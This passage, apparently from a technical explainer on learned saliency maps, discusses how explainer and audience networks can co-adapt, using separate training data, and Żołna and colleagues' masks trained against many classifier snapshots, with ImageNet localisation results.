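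An explainer and audience that train together may adapt to each other in ways that help no other model. One way to check is to freeze the explainer and train new audiences, preferably with other architectures, alongside controls that receive shuffled maps. Raghu and colleagues used such controls to show that the position of their masks mattered. *Learning to Scaffold* also trains its explainer and student together, so training a new student would show how much of the gain depends on that pairing. New audiences can't, however, show which of two identical copies an explainer uses.

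**Separate data for explainer and audience.** If the explainer makes maps only for images it has not trained on, the maps cannot contain memorised labels for those images. This argument rests more on logic than experiment, because nobody appears to have compared separate and shared data in LeaSE. Fernandes and colleagues used separate reviews for teacher and student, but the same training images for both on CIFAR-100. Their gains were larger on the reviews, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the separate data. The final test also needs images that were not used to train either model or choose the architecture.

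**Maps made against many classifiers.** Żołna and colleagues train a separate network to produce a map $m$ that works for a whole distribution of classifiers $f$:

$$m = \arg\max_{m'}\; \mathbb{E}_f\big[S(m', f)\big]$$

The score $S$ is high if deleting the marked pixels leaves the classifier unsure of the class, and a penalty keeps the marked area small. In practice, the classifiers are snapshots of one network that keeps training on both plain and masked images. When the map-maker removes one piece of evidence, the network can learn to use another, which the map-maker then has to remove too.

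On ImageNet, boxes drawn around the marked areas missed the object in 36.1% of images, compared with 53.5% for a map-maker trained against one fixed classifier. Training against only the classifier's latest snapshot gave 36.5%, so most of the improvement came from letting the classifier change, not from keeping many snapshots. Żołna and colleagues tested the masks on 37 other networks, including 20 newly trained ones. Most of these failed on images with the marked pixels deleted, even after software filled the holes from their surroundings. With masks made against the fixed classifier, filling the holes restored much of the accuracy.

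Such maps are less likely to contain a code that only one explainer and its audience share. But they are poor evidence about any particular model, as Phang and colleagues warned, and they offer little protection against shortcuts in the training data. For example, if every snapshot can recognise ships by the sea around them, the map-maker will learn to mark the sea as important.
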